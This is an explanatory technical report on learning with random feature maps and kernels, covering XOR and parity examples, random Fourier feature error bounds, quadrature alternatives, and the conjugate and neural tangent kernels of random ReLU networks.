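# Random feature maps and kernels: what they can and cannot learn, and whether the randomness can be removed

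## What does it mean to learn with a random feature map?

A feature map is a function φ that turns an input x, such as an image or a string of bits, into a list of numbers φ(x), the features of x. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x). For a yes-or-no question, the sign of that sum gives the answer. With a random feature map, the learner draws φ from a probability distribution before seeing any labelled examples, then keeps φ fixed and trains only the weights w.

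This arrangement is attractive because fitting the weights is a convex problem under the usual losses, so there are no bad local optima. Success then depends on whether the map has turned a hard problem into a linear one.

### XOR, with and without the extra feature

The standard small example is XOR on two bits, each written as +1 or −1. The label is y = x₁x₂, which is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. No linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b gets the sign right on all four inputs. The inputs (+1,+1) and (−1,−1) require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The other two inputs similarly give b < 0.

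Oregon State University's *Exploration 2.5*, a page from a machine learning course, fixes this by adding the product x₃ = x₁x₂ as a third feature. The weights (0, 0, 1) then classify every input correctly, with the plane x₃ = 0 separating the two labels. On the original square, this boundary is a pair of crossing lines, which no linear predictor on x₁ and x₂ can produce. Whether a data set is linearly separable therefore depends on the feature map.

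The margin is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest feature vector. It is 1 in the XOR example, but multiplying every feature by ten would make it 10. To remove this dependence on scale, we usually shrink the feature vectors to length at most 1 and find the shortest w for which the output reaches at least 1 on the correct side for every input. The length of this w is the weight norm R, which equals one over the margin. The XOR vectors (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) have length √3, so after shrinking, the margin is 1/√3 and R = √3. A map consisting of the product alone would give R = 1, so including the two features that don't help with XOR raises R from 1 to √3.

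### Kernels

The kernel of a feature map measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their feature vectors, K(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩. For the three-feature XOR map, K is 3 when the two inputs are the same and −1 when they differ.

A learner who keeps w short can work with K alone, without computing φ. Any w is the sum of a part built from the training inputs' feature vectors and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part changes no prediction on the training data and only makes w longer, so the best w has none of it. The prediction for a new x is therefore a weighted sum of K(xᵢ, x) over the training inputs xᵢ. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) presents this "kernel trick" as the solution to the heavy computation that very large feature spaces require, including infinite ones. The method needs a table of K for every pair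 of training examples, which has a trillion entries for a million examples.

### Four losses

A loss measures how bad a predictor's output ŷ is when the true label is y. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020), a learning-theory paper central to the rest of this report, uses four losses.

- The 0/1 loss is 1 if ŷy ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, so it counts wrong signs.
- The margin loss is 1 if ŷy ≤ 1, so it also counts right answers that are too timid.
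- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ŷy).
- The squared loss is ½(ŷ − y)², and it applies to real-valued targets as well.

For a true label of +1 they compare as follows.

| Output ŷ | 0/1 | Margin | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the label is 1, the squared loss is the same for a prediction of 3, which has the right sign, as for −1, which has the wrong one. A random feature map may therefore be adequate for predicting a function's sign even if it matches the function's values very poorly. Each theorem about random features is proved for a particular loss, and extending it to another loss is often impossible or unproven. For example, doubling w doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so the norm of w has no meaning under the 0/1 loss, which depends only on signs.

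### Few features or small weights

With enough features, a linear predictor can fit any labels, even random ones. In that case, a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that it will do well on new inputs. There are two standard ways to rule this out.

One is to use few features. With d features and m training examples, the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on fresh data is at most about √(d/m) on average, for all weight vectors at once. Getting that gap down to ε takes about d/ε² examples. (When some weight vector fits the data perfectly, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a better rate for the 0/1 loss, roughly d/ε, but the quadratic version is the simpler rule and the one Kamath and colleagues work with.)

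The other is to keep the weights short and allow any number of features, even infinitely many. For feature vectors of length at most 1 and weights of norm at most R, the corresponding gap is about R/√m, so the sample size is about R²/ε².

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compare the two guarantees on the task of deciding whether a short document is about sports. Each feature records whether one dictionary word occurs in the document, and English has more than 100,000 words, so d > 100,000. But weights on a few dozen words should be enough, and the documents are short, so they put the quantity that plays the role of R² below 10,000. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of examples needed from ten million to one million. However, the norm-based guarantee compares the learner with the best hinge loss that short weight vectors can reach, which may be much worse than the best 0/1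 loss without that restriction.

"Short" here always means short in Euclidean length. Kamath and colleagues deliberately exclude other penalties. A learner that penalises the sum of the absolute weights could use one feature per candidate function and learn any finite collection, but that amounts to searching the collection directly, and the kernel trick does not help with it.

### What the learner knows in advance

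In learning theory, the target function is known only to belong to some set of functions, the hypothesis class. A good feature map must therefore work for every function in the class, with different weights for different functions.

Parity functions are the hardest test of this. On n bits of ±1, a parity function is the product of the bits in some subset, so XOR is the parity of two bits. There are 2ⁿ parities, one for each subset. Under uniformly random inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated, so knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the other. This is because their product is itself a parity that equals +1 exactly as often as −1.

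Take n = 30. The obvious map has one feature per parity, which is about 1.07 billion features, and the d/ε² rule at ε = 0.1 then asks for over 100 billion examples. Controlling the norm does not help, because after shrinking the feature vectors to length 1 the required R² is again 2³⁰. Yet the class itself is not hard to learn from data. By the textbook bound for finite classes, a learner who simply picks any parity consistent with 254 random examples will, with probability 99%, be wrong on at most a tenth of new inputs. (Finding that parity takes some algebra, but no feature map.)

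In the known-distribution setting, the learner chooses the feature map knowing how the inputs are distributed, but not how they are labelled. Kamath and colleagues liken this to having unlimited unlabelled data. In the distribution-free setting, one choice has to work for every input distribution. Knowing the distribution can help a lot. For example, if all bits except the first always equal +1, every parity reduces to either x₁ or the constant 1, so two features cover the entire class. The same two features are nearly useless for learning parities on uniformly random inputs.

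### Where the randomness enters

To learn with a random feature map, the learner fixes a probability distribution over maps, draws one map φ from it, and only then looks at the labels and fits the weights w. The weights can depend on φ and the target, but φ cannot depend on the target or the labels. Learning succeeds if, for each function in the class, the error of the best weights, averaged over draws of φ, is at most ε.

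XOR is a small example of this. Let a feature be max(0, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), where two coin flips set u₁ and u₂ to +1 or −1. The feature equals 2 at the input x = u and 0 at the other three inputs. Draw k of these features independently and add a constant feature. Linear weights can then compute XOR if the draws of u include both inputs that share a label, which has probability (1 − 2^(1−k))², or 88% for five features and 99.6% for ten. Otherwise, the best weights still get three of the four inputs right. On uniform inputs, the average error is about 3% with five features and 0.1% with ten.

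This is a small neural network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Random sampling is unnecessary for two bits, since one could list all four features or just use x₁x₂. With many bits, there are too many features to list, so sampling some of them seems sensible.

Three random feature maps dominate the literature. Random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, are cosines of random linear combinations of the input. They approximate a kernel whose matrix would take too much computation to build. The conjugate kernel, which Amit Daniely analysed in 2017, uses the last hidden layer of a randomly initialised network as features. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights, taken here at random initialisation.

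### Randomness is one allowance, error another

The classical theory of feature maps required one fixed map under which linear predictors reproduce every function in the class on every input. Random feature maps relax this requirement in two ways at once, and it is easy to attribute the effect of one relaxation to the other.

Error without randomness is a perfectly good idea. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, motivate it by noting that learning tolerates mistakes anyway, so that an exact representation can be more than anyone needs. Under their definition the map is fixed, and for every function in the class and every input distribution some weights must err on at most a fraction ε of inputs. (For ε of one half or more this is trivial, because a constant answer will do.)

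For XOR, the raw input bits plus a constant feature meet that standard at ε = 1/4. A linear predictor can get any three of the four inputs right, so for any input distribution the learner can choose weights that err only on the least likely input, which has probability at most 1/4. Alternatively, the learner can pick the input to get wrong uniformly at random, so that each input comes out right with probability 3/4. Bindua and colleagues prove that the two descriptions are always equivalent. A feature map that is allowed some error can therefore be fixed, with the randomness only in the weights.

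Randomness does not help a feature map that must have zero error, at least for finitely many functions and inputs. If the average error over the draw is exactly zero, then almost every draw has zero error on every function, so the learner can use one such draw as a fixed map.

Kamath and colleagues showed that random maps that may err are more powerful than classical maps, which are fixed and exact, and cannot "always be de-randomized and made exact". For some classes, a random map with few features has small average error under every input distribution, but any fixed map that reproduces the class exactly needs enormously many features.

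That result compares a random map that may err with a fixed map that may not, so it does not show how much of the gap is due to randomness. Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2024), in *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces*, separate the effects of randomness and error by defining both a fixed map that may err and a random map that may err. A fixed map is a special case of a random one, so the random version never needs more features. In May 2026, Bindua and colleagues still listed as open the question of how many fewer it can need for classes in general.

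## How do random Fourier features approximate a kernel, and how many are needed?

Random Fourier features use randomness to compute with a kernel chosen in advance. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. No finite list of features reproduces this kernel exactly, so using it exactly requires the kernel trick. The standard algorithm is kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared loss plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of w. For n examples, it stores n² numbers and takes about n³ steps.

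In 2007, training a nonlinear classifier on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation. Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* replaced the kernel's infinite feature map with D random features whose inner products approximate the kernel. With n training examples, ridge regression on those features stores nD numbers and takes about nD² steps, so the saving depends on how small D can be.

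### From the kernel to random cosines

The method applies to shift-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference Δ = x − y. Scale the kernel so that k(0) = 1. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function k(Δ) of this kind is the kernel of some feature map exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution p. For a real-valued kernel this amounts to

k(Δ) = the average of cos(ω·Δ) over frequencies ω drawn from p.

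For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, p is the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, where d is the input dimension. For the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖Δ‖₁), each coordinate of ω follows a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large frequencies.

Sampling ω from p gives an estimate cos(ω·(x − y)) that is right on average, but it involves both points at once, and a feature may depend on only one. A random phase b, drawn uniformly from 0 to 2π, separates them through the identity

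2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·y + b) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2b).

The last term averages to zero over b, whatever x, y and ω are. The average of what remains is k(x − y). So the learner draws D frequencies and D phases and uses

φ(x) = √(2/D) · (cos(ω₁·x + b₁), …, cos(ω_D·x + b_D)).

The inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ is then an average of D independent estimates, each with mean k(x − y), where k is the Gaussian kernel.

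A second version uses no phases. Since cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β, each frequency can supply a cosine feature and a sine feature, so D features use D/2 frequencies.

### Two points, worked through

Take x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and σ = 1. The squared distance is 2, so the kernel value is e⁻¹ = 0.368. Suppose the first draw is ω = (0.5, −1.2) and b = 2. The two features are √2·cos(2.5) = −1.13 and √2·cos(0.8) = 0.99. Their product is −1.12, which is far from 0.368, so the method has to average such products over many draws.

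Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, computed the variance of the average exactly. For the random-phase features it is

(1/D) · [1 + ½k(2Δ) − k(Δ)²].

Here k(2Δ) = e⁻⁴ = 0.018, so the variance is 0.874/D. The typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.093 at D = 100 and 0.0093 at D = 10,000. The estimate usually falls between 0.27 and 0.46 with 100 features, and between 0.359 and 0.377 with 10,000. Each additional correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many features. These numbers don't depend on the input dimension, so they would be the same for two points at the same distance in a thousand dimensions.

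The cosine-and-sine version has variance (1/D)·[1 + k(2Δ) − 2k(Δ)²], or 0.748/D in the example. For the Gaussian kernel, this is never higher than the variance of the random-phase version. When x = y, the cosine-and-sine version has zero error because cos² + sin² = 1, whereas the random-phase version has a typical error of 0.07 at D = 100. Sutherland and Schneider nevertheless found that all three machine-learning libraries they knew of used random phases.

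### All pairs at once

A learner uses the kernel on many pairs of points, so it helps to control the largest error over a whole region. Rahimi and Recht proved such a bound, and Sutherland and Schneider tightened it. For inputs in a region of diameter ℓ and the cosine-and-sine features,

Pr[largest error ≥ ε] ≤ 66 · (σ_p ℓ/ε)² · exp(−Dε²/(8(d + 2))),

where σ_p² is the average squared length of ω (equal to d for the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1). The proof lays a finite net of points over the possible differences x − y. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded random numbers, makes a large error unlikely at every point of the net. Between the net's points, the error cannot change much because the kernel and its approximation both have limited slope. For the Laplacian kernel σ_p is infinite and the bound is empty.

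Solving for D gives roughly (d/ε²)·log(σ_p ℓ/ε) features. Halving the error roughly quadruples this number, and doubling the dimension roughly doubles it. The number grows only logarithmically with the size of the region.

The constants matter, though. For d = 10, ℓ = 10 and σ = 1, the formula gives 195,000 features for an error below 0.1 everywhere with probability 99%. Sutherland and Schneider's sharper version, which uses the variance, lowers this to 93,000. Their corresponding bound for random-phase features (with 98 in place of 66 and 32(d + 1) in place of 8(d + 2)) gives 729,000. For a single pair of points, a typical error of 0.1 takes fewer than 100 features.

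Much of this gap exists because the proven bounds are loose. Sutherland and Schneider measured the largest error for the Gaussian kernel on an interval, with D from 50 to 10,000 and 1,000 draws at each D. The error fell almost exactly as 1/√D (the fitted exponent was between −0.502 and −0.496), and every bound they plotted was well above the measured error.

Sriperumbudur and Szabó (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features*, proved that 1/√D is also the right rate in theory, where the older bound gave √(log D/D). They present their result as a large saving in features for wide regions too, but solving the older bound for D already gives a number of features that grows only logarithmically with ℓ. Their constants are also much bigger, and in the example above their theorem requires more than 21 million frequencies. *The Error Probability of Random Fourier Features is Dimensionality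 Independent* (2017) shows a similar problem by rewriting the newer bound as a failure probability, which contains the size of the region raised to the power 1,024d.

No finite number of random Fourier features approximates the Gaussian kernel with small error over all of space. The kernel tends to zero as the distance between points grows, while a finite sum of cosines keeps returning close to 1, its value at distance zero.

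The uniform bound has changed little since 2015. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the version with constant 66, and *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026) uses the version with constant 98.

### How many features for n examples?

A learner cares about the error of the predictions, and a good kernel approximation is only one way to make that small. Rahimi and Recht's next paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), does without a kernel. It allows any features φ(x; w) with values between −1 and 1, draws K parameter vectors w from a distribution p, and fits one weight per feature, none larger than C/K. The benchmark is the best function of the form

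f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w).

For the hinge loss and similar losses, the loss on fresh data exceeds the benchmark's by at most a constant times C·(1/√n + 1/√K), with high probability.

The 1/√n comes from having finitely many examples. The 1/√K comes from approximating a given f with a random sum in which each sampled feature wₖ has weight α(wₖ)/(K·p(wₖ)). The expected value of this sum is f, and because it averages K terms of size at most C, its error is about C/√K. C is large whenever f relies on features that p rarely draws.

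Under this guarantee, most draws are good for any given target function f, but the proof does not show that any single draw is good for every f. Rahimi and Recht point out that this is why the result does not contradict known lower bounds for fixed sets of basis functions.

The experiments used features called decision stumps, which only check whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold. They compared random stumps with AdaBoost, an algorithm that selects its stumps one by one to fix the remaining mistakes. More random stumps were needed to match AdaBoost's accuracy, but they reached a given error rate ten to a thousand times faster.

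Balancing 1/√n against 1/√K suggests using about as many features as examples. That would save no memory, because a table of n examples by n features is as large as the kernel matrix. Sutherland and Schneider reached the same count by bounding how far an error in the kernel can shift the predictions of ridge regression.

*Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) showed that far fewer features are enough for the squared loss. With λ = 1/√n and a constant times √n·log n random features, the expected squared error exceeds that of the best function in the kernel's function space by at most a constant times 1/√n. This space consists of the weighted sums of K(xᵢ, ·) and their limits. Full kernel ridge regression has the same guarantee, and no method has a better worst-case rate. For a million examples, √n·log n is about 14,000. A table with that many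 features per example has about 14 billion entries, compared with a trillion in the kernel matrix.

This is because ridge regression strongly shrinks the directions in feature space whose kernel eigenvalues are below λ, so errors there hardly matter. When k(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1, so at most √n of them can exceed 1/√n. The random features therefore have to capture about √n directions, and the logarithmic factor comes from sampling the features at random.

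The theorem assumes that the kernel's space contains a best function, and it does not specify the constant in front of √n·log n. Rudi and Rosasco gave no matching lower bound on the number of features.

Recent work has mostly widened these conditions. *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (2025) proves the √n·log n feature count for a family of algorithms and for vector-valued outputs, and cites a 2023 result by Lanthaler and Nelsen that removes the logarithm in one case. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) studies targets outside the kernel's function space, which most earlier analyses exclude. All these guarantees need a well-chosen λ, and *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features* (2026) gives an early-stopping rule for choosing it.

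Random Fourier features work well on some real data sets and badly on others. On Adult, a census data set with 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht's 500 Fourier features gave a test error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, against 15.1% in 7 minutes for an exact support vector machine (a kernel classifier that uses the hinge loss). On Forest Cover, with 522,000 examples, 5,000 Fourier features gave 11.6% in 71 minutes, against 2.2% in 44 hours for the exact machine. Rahimi and Recht attribute this failure to the type of task, because memorising many individual examples helps on Forest Cover and smooth cosines are poor at that. Their other random map, which cuts the input space into boxes at random and records which box a point falls in, matched the exact machine's 2.2% in 25 minutes.

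### Features that fit the distribution of inputs

Plain random Fourier features are sampled without regard to the data. Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, showed what a learner gains by adapting the sampling to a known input distribution. The learner draws some features more often than p would, then divides each feature by the square root of the factor by which its probability changed, which keeps the mean kernel the same. The best factors favour features that carry directions that still matter at the level λ but that p rarely samples.

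For example, suppose the kernel's m-th eigenvalue is 1/m², each random feature is one of its eigenfunctions, and λ = 0.0001. The hundredth eigenfunction still matters because its eigenvalue equals λ. Plain sampling picks eigenfunction m with probability proportional to 1/m², so it picks the hundredth only once in about 16,000 draws. Bach's weighting raises that probability to roughly one in 300.

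The number of features then depends on the degrees of freedom, d(λ) = Σ μₘ/(μₘ + λ), where μₘ are the eigenvalues. In the example, d(λ) is about 157. Bach proved that 5·d(λ)·log(16·d(λ)/δ) features are enough, with probability 1 − δ, to approximate every function of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space to within an average squared error of 4λ.

Unlike the kitchen-sinks guarantee, this one covers all those functions with a single draw, so a learner who finds a good draw can keep it as a fixed map. Bach also proved a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors and holds for any set of features. So for this error measure and a known input distribution, carefully chosen fixed features can beat importance-weighted random sampling by at most a logarithmic factor. The ideal sampling probabilities are hard to use in practice because they depend on the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which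 the learner seldom knows.

In the Nyström method, the learner picks M training inputs z₁, …, z_M and uses the kernel values k(x, z₁), …, k(x, z_M) as features, after a linear transformation that makes the resulting kernel exact on the chosen points. The learner can choose these points uniformly or favour those with high leverage scores, which measure how much a point adds to what the others already cover. Because the map needs a sample of inputs, it belongs to the known-distribution setting. Sriperumbudur and Szabó note that such methods approximate only the kernel matrix of the data, while Fourier features approximate the kernel as a function.

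Rudi and Rosasco describe a learning problem by two numbers. The first, γ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how slowly the eigenvalues decay, so a larger γ means a richer function space. The second, r, runs from ½ to 1 and measures how regular the target is. The table gives the number of features that, by their formulas, preserve the rate of full kernel ridge regression when n = 1,000,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

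| Problem | Error rate | Plain random | Importance-weighted | Nyström, uniform | Nyström, leverage scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, r = ½ (worst case) | n^(−1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| γ = ½, r = ¾ | n^(−3/4) | 5,600 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| γ = 0, r = ½ | n^(−1) | 1,000,000 | constant | 1,000,000 | constant |

In the worst case, it makes no difference whether the learner uses plain or importance-weighted random features. On easier problems a better error rate is possible, but reaching it takes more plain features than importance-weighted ones. Rudi and Rosasco tested the predicted number of importance-weighted features on a spline kernel with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, counting how many were needed to come within 5% of the error of full kernel regression. The counts agreed with the prediction to within one standard deviation.

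### Fixed frequencies in place of random ones

The kernel is an integral over frequencies, and numerical analysis has good deterministic methods for computing integrals. Whether these methods can replace random frequencies is a narrower question than whether every random map has a deterministic counterpart, because they only need to reproduce one known kernel.

Gaussian quadrature chooses L points and L weights so that the weighted sum is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2L − 1. For the standard normal distribution, the three-point rule uses the frequency 0 with weight 2/3 and the frequencies ±√3 with weight 1/6 each. In one dimension, it replaces exp(−Δ²/2) by 2/3 + ⅓·cos(√3Δ). In two dimensions, the grid of all combinations has nine points, which give nine features. For the two points of the worked example, this fixed map gives 0.376, an error of 0.008. It takes about 13,000 random-phase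 features to make the typical error that small.

The same rule fails for distant points. In one dimension at distance 3, it gives 0.82, while the kernel is 0.01. A polynomial of fixed degree approximates a cosine well only over a limited range, so longer distances require a higher degree, which takes a great many points in high dimensions.

For a fixed dimension, the number of features needed by the fixed maps in *Gaussian Quadrature for Kernel Features* (Dao, De Sa and Ré, 2017) grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, while random maps need on the order of 1/ε². But the error bound for the fixed maps is useful only if they are exact for polynomials up to a degree R above about 2.7 times the squared diameter of the region (for σ = 1). For a diameter of 5, exactness up to degree 80 guarantees an error below 0.005. This requires satisfying about 3,300 polynomial conditions in two dimensions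 and about 10²⁴ in 25 dimensions. The bound also requires a frequency distribution without heavy tails, which excludes the Laplacian kernel unless the learner first smooths it.

There are more economical rules than a full grid. *Towards a Unified Quadrature Framework for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2020) studies one of degree 3 with 2d + 1 points and one of degree 5 with 2d² + 1. Taylor features are another fixed choice. They come from writing the Gaussian kernel (σ = 1) as

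exp(−‖x‖²/2) · exp(−‖y‖²/2) · Σⱼ (x·y)ʲ/j!

and cutting off the sum, so that each feature is a product of input coordinates times exp(−‖x‖²/2). This works well for points near the origin. In the worked example x·y = 0, and a single feature is exact. For other points, the sum has to run well past degree ‖x‖·‖y‖. Rahimi and Recht note that the quality of Taylor approximations worsens exponentially with the dimension.

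The following table counts the features, with 784 dimensions standing for a 28 × 28 pixel image.

| Fixed map | d = 2 | d = 25 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, three points per coordinate | 9 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 10³⁷⁴ |
| Degree-3 rule | 5 | 51 | 1,569 |
| Degree-5 rule | 9 | 1,251 | 1,229,313 |
| Taylor features to degree 4 | 15 | 23,751 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Dao and colleagues compared quadrature rules with random Fourier features for the Gaussian kernel in 25 dimensions. With 1,000 features each, a rule exact for polynomials up to degree 2 had much smaller errors than random features when the points were close together. A sparse grid, which keeps only the most useful part of the full grid, used 1,351 features and had very small errors in small regions but larger errors than random features in wide ones. Because a full grid is too large to use in 25 dimensions, they also sampled a random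 subset of its points in proportion to their weights. The errors were essentially the same as for random Fourier features at every region diameter.

On image and speech data (MNIST and TIMIT), combining quadrature with random sampling cut the kernel approximation error by up to a factor of three, but classification accuracy was comparable to that of random features. The clearest gain was for sparse ANOVA kernels, which sum terms that each depend on only a few coordinates. This structure splits one large quadrature problem into many small ones, and Dao and colleagues needed a number of features proportional to d, while the number in the guarantee for random features grows as d³.

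Cloninger, Le Gia and Mhaskar (2026), in *Spectral Bounds for Kernel Quadrature*, give a different reason to use quadrature. They say that learning guarantees require accurate values for all the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, and that random features often need to outnumber the examples to achieve this. With the Gaussian kernel on five-dimensional data, quadrature with a few grid points per coordinate reduced the eigenvalue error almost to zero, while the error with random features remained large. Quadrature had a smaller advantage for a kernel from a network with ReLU units, max(0, ·), whose features are not smooth.

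Their criticism of random features applies mainly when λ is small. At λ = 1/√n, Rudi and Rosasco's theorem already gives the optimal worst-case rate with many fewer features than examples. The grid still has mᵈ points for m points per coordinate. Cloninger and colleagues avoid storing all of them by keeping one short list per coordinate and multiplying sums. This makes kernel values quick to compute, but a general linear predictor on the grid features would still have mᵈ weights. If every input coordinate lies between −τ and τ, their error bound starts to shrink only once m exceeds τ². For τ = 5 in five dimensions, that means almost ten million grid points.

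Quasi-Monte Carlo methods stay closer to random sampling, but use sequences of points that fill the unit cube more evenly than random points do, and convert them into frequencies with the distribution p. Dao and colleagues cite an error of order (log D)ᵈ/D for this approach, against 1/√D for random frequencies. Ignoring constants, the first error is smaller above about 5,500 features in two dimensions, but only above about 3 × 10¹⁵ in five. The guarantee is therefore of no use beyond a few dimensions, although the actual error can be smaller.

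Orthogonal random features, which Felix Yu and colleagues proposed in 2016, fix only part of the draw. The frequencies come in blocks of d that are exactly perpendicular to each other, while each single frequency keeps its distribution. The mean kernel doesn't change, but the directions no longer overlap by accident. For one full block and large d, the variance of the cosine-and-sine estimate is multiplied by

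1 − z⁴e^(−z²)/(1 − e^(−z²))²,

where z is the distance between the two points in bandwidths. This cuts the variance by 92% at z = 1, by 72% at the distance √2 of the worked example, and by 1% at z = 3. Unlike the grids, orthogonal features can keep their edge in high dimensions, provided that the bandwidth grows along with the typical distance between points. A learner who uses fewer than d frequencies gets a proportionally smaller gain.

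Other structured draws reduce computing time rather than the number of features needed. One of them, Fastfood, replaces the matrix of random frequencies with a product of simple matrices that is quicker to apply. According to the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), Fastfood's error bound for the Gaussian kernel is larger than that of ordinary random Fourier features by a factor of about √log(d/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

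## What kernels does a randomly initialised neural network define?

Random Fourier features form a small neural network with cosines as hidden units, in which the learner trains only the output weights. Rahimi and Recht chose the kernel first and then looked for random features to match it. In an ordinary neural network, the architecture and the random starting weights determine the kernel.

### Freezing the hidden layer

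Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and the ReLU nonlinearity max(0, ·):

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

The learner draws each entry of the hidden weights wⱼ from the standard normal distribution, never changes them, and trains only the output weights vⱼ. This is a random feature map with m features, and its kernel is the conjugate kernel of the network:

K(x, x') = (1/m) · Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) max(0, wⱼ·x').

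The sum is an average of m independent terms, so for large m it approaches the mean kernel. Cho and Saul derived this mean in closed form in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009). Polar coordinates give a short derivation.

Let θ be the angle between x and x'. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and x' affects the two inner products, and that part is a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. Call its length r and its angle from x ψ. Then w·x = r|x| cos ψ and w·x' = r|x'| cos(ψ − θ). The angle ψ is uniform and independent of r, and the average of r² is 2. Both inner products are positive only if ψ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, a window of width π − θ. The mean kernel is therefore

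|x||x'| · 2 · (1/2π) · ∫ cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) dψ,

with the integral running over that window. The product of cosines equals ½[cos θ + cos(2ψ − θ)], and its two halves integrate to ½(π − θ) cos θ and ½ sin θ. This gives

K(x, x') = (1/2π) · |x||x'| · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Cho and Saul call it an arc-cosine kernel. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60°, the bracket is 0.866 + 1.047, so the kernel is 0.304. At 90° only the sine term is nonzero, and the kernel is 1/(2π) = 0.159. Identical inputs give 0.5, and opposite inputs give 0 because no unit is active on both x and −x. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between inputs, this one depends on their angle and lengths and has no bandwidth to tune.

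On the XOR inputs, which have length √2, the kernel is 1 for an input with itself, 0.318 for inputs that differ in one bit and 0 for inputs that differ in both. The XOR labels are an eigenvector of the 4 × 4 kernel matrix, with eigenvalue 1 − 2 × 0.318 = 0.363. The shortest weight vector that computes XOR has squared length 4/0.363 = 11, so R is 3.3, whereas it was only √3 for the hand-made map (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). ReLU features contain the product x₁x₂, but it makes up a small part of their length.

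The mean kernel also has a feature map with no randomness in it. For inputs of length 1, write u for cos θ. Doubling the formula, so that identical inputs give 1, and expanding it in powers of u gives

κ₁(u) = 0.318 + 0.5u + 0.159u² + 0.013u⁴ + …

Each power uᵏ is an inner product of all the degree-k products of coordinates, so suitably weighted polynomial features reproduce the kernel exactly, though infinitely many are needed. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, explain that every nonlinearity gives such a series, whose coefficients are squares and so never negative. Conversely, any series with non-negative coefficients is the conjugate kernel of some nonlinearity, provided that the inputs lie on the unit sphere.

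### Adding layers

A second hidden layer does to the first layer's output what the first layer did to x. If the first layer is very wide, the cosine of the angle between its outputs for x and x' is close to κ₁(u), so the second layer's kernel is κ₁ applied to that cosine. For inputs on the unit sphere, the conjugate kernel after ℓ hidden layers is

κ⁽⁰⁾(u) = u, κ⁽ˡ⁾(u) = κ₁(κ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(u)), where κ₁(u) = (1/π) · (√(1 − u²) + (π − arccos u) u).

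Without the doubling, each layer would halve the squared length of its input, so only about a thousandth would remain after ten layers. Common initialisation schemes include a similar factor for the same reason.

For two perpendicular inputs, the recursion gives a kernel value of 0.318 after one hidden layer, 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three. After ten layers, the value is 0.87 for perpendicular inputs and 0.85 for opposite ones. Depth alone therefore makes the conjugate kernel give nearly the same value for every pair of inputs, at least for a plain ReLU network.

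### The neural tangent kernel

The conjugate kernel belongs to a network that trains only its last layer. To describe training of all the weights, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, used the derivative of the output with respect to every weight as the feature vector. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such gradients:

K(x, x') = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x')/∂θₚ,

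where the sum runs over all weights θₚ, and the θₚ have nothing to do with the angle θ.

For the network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the output with respect to vⱼ is max(0, wⱼ·x)/√m, the same feature as in the conjugate kernel. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is vⱼx/√m if unit j is active on x and zero otherwise. With 1,000 hidden units and images of 784 pixels, the conjugate kernel has 1,000 features and the NTK has 785,000.

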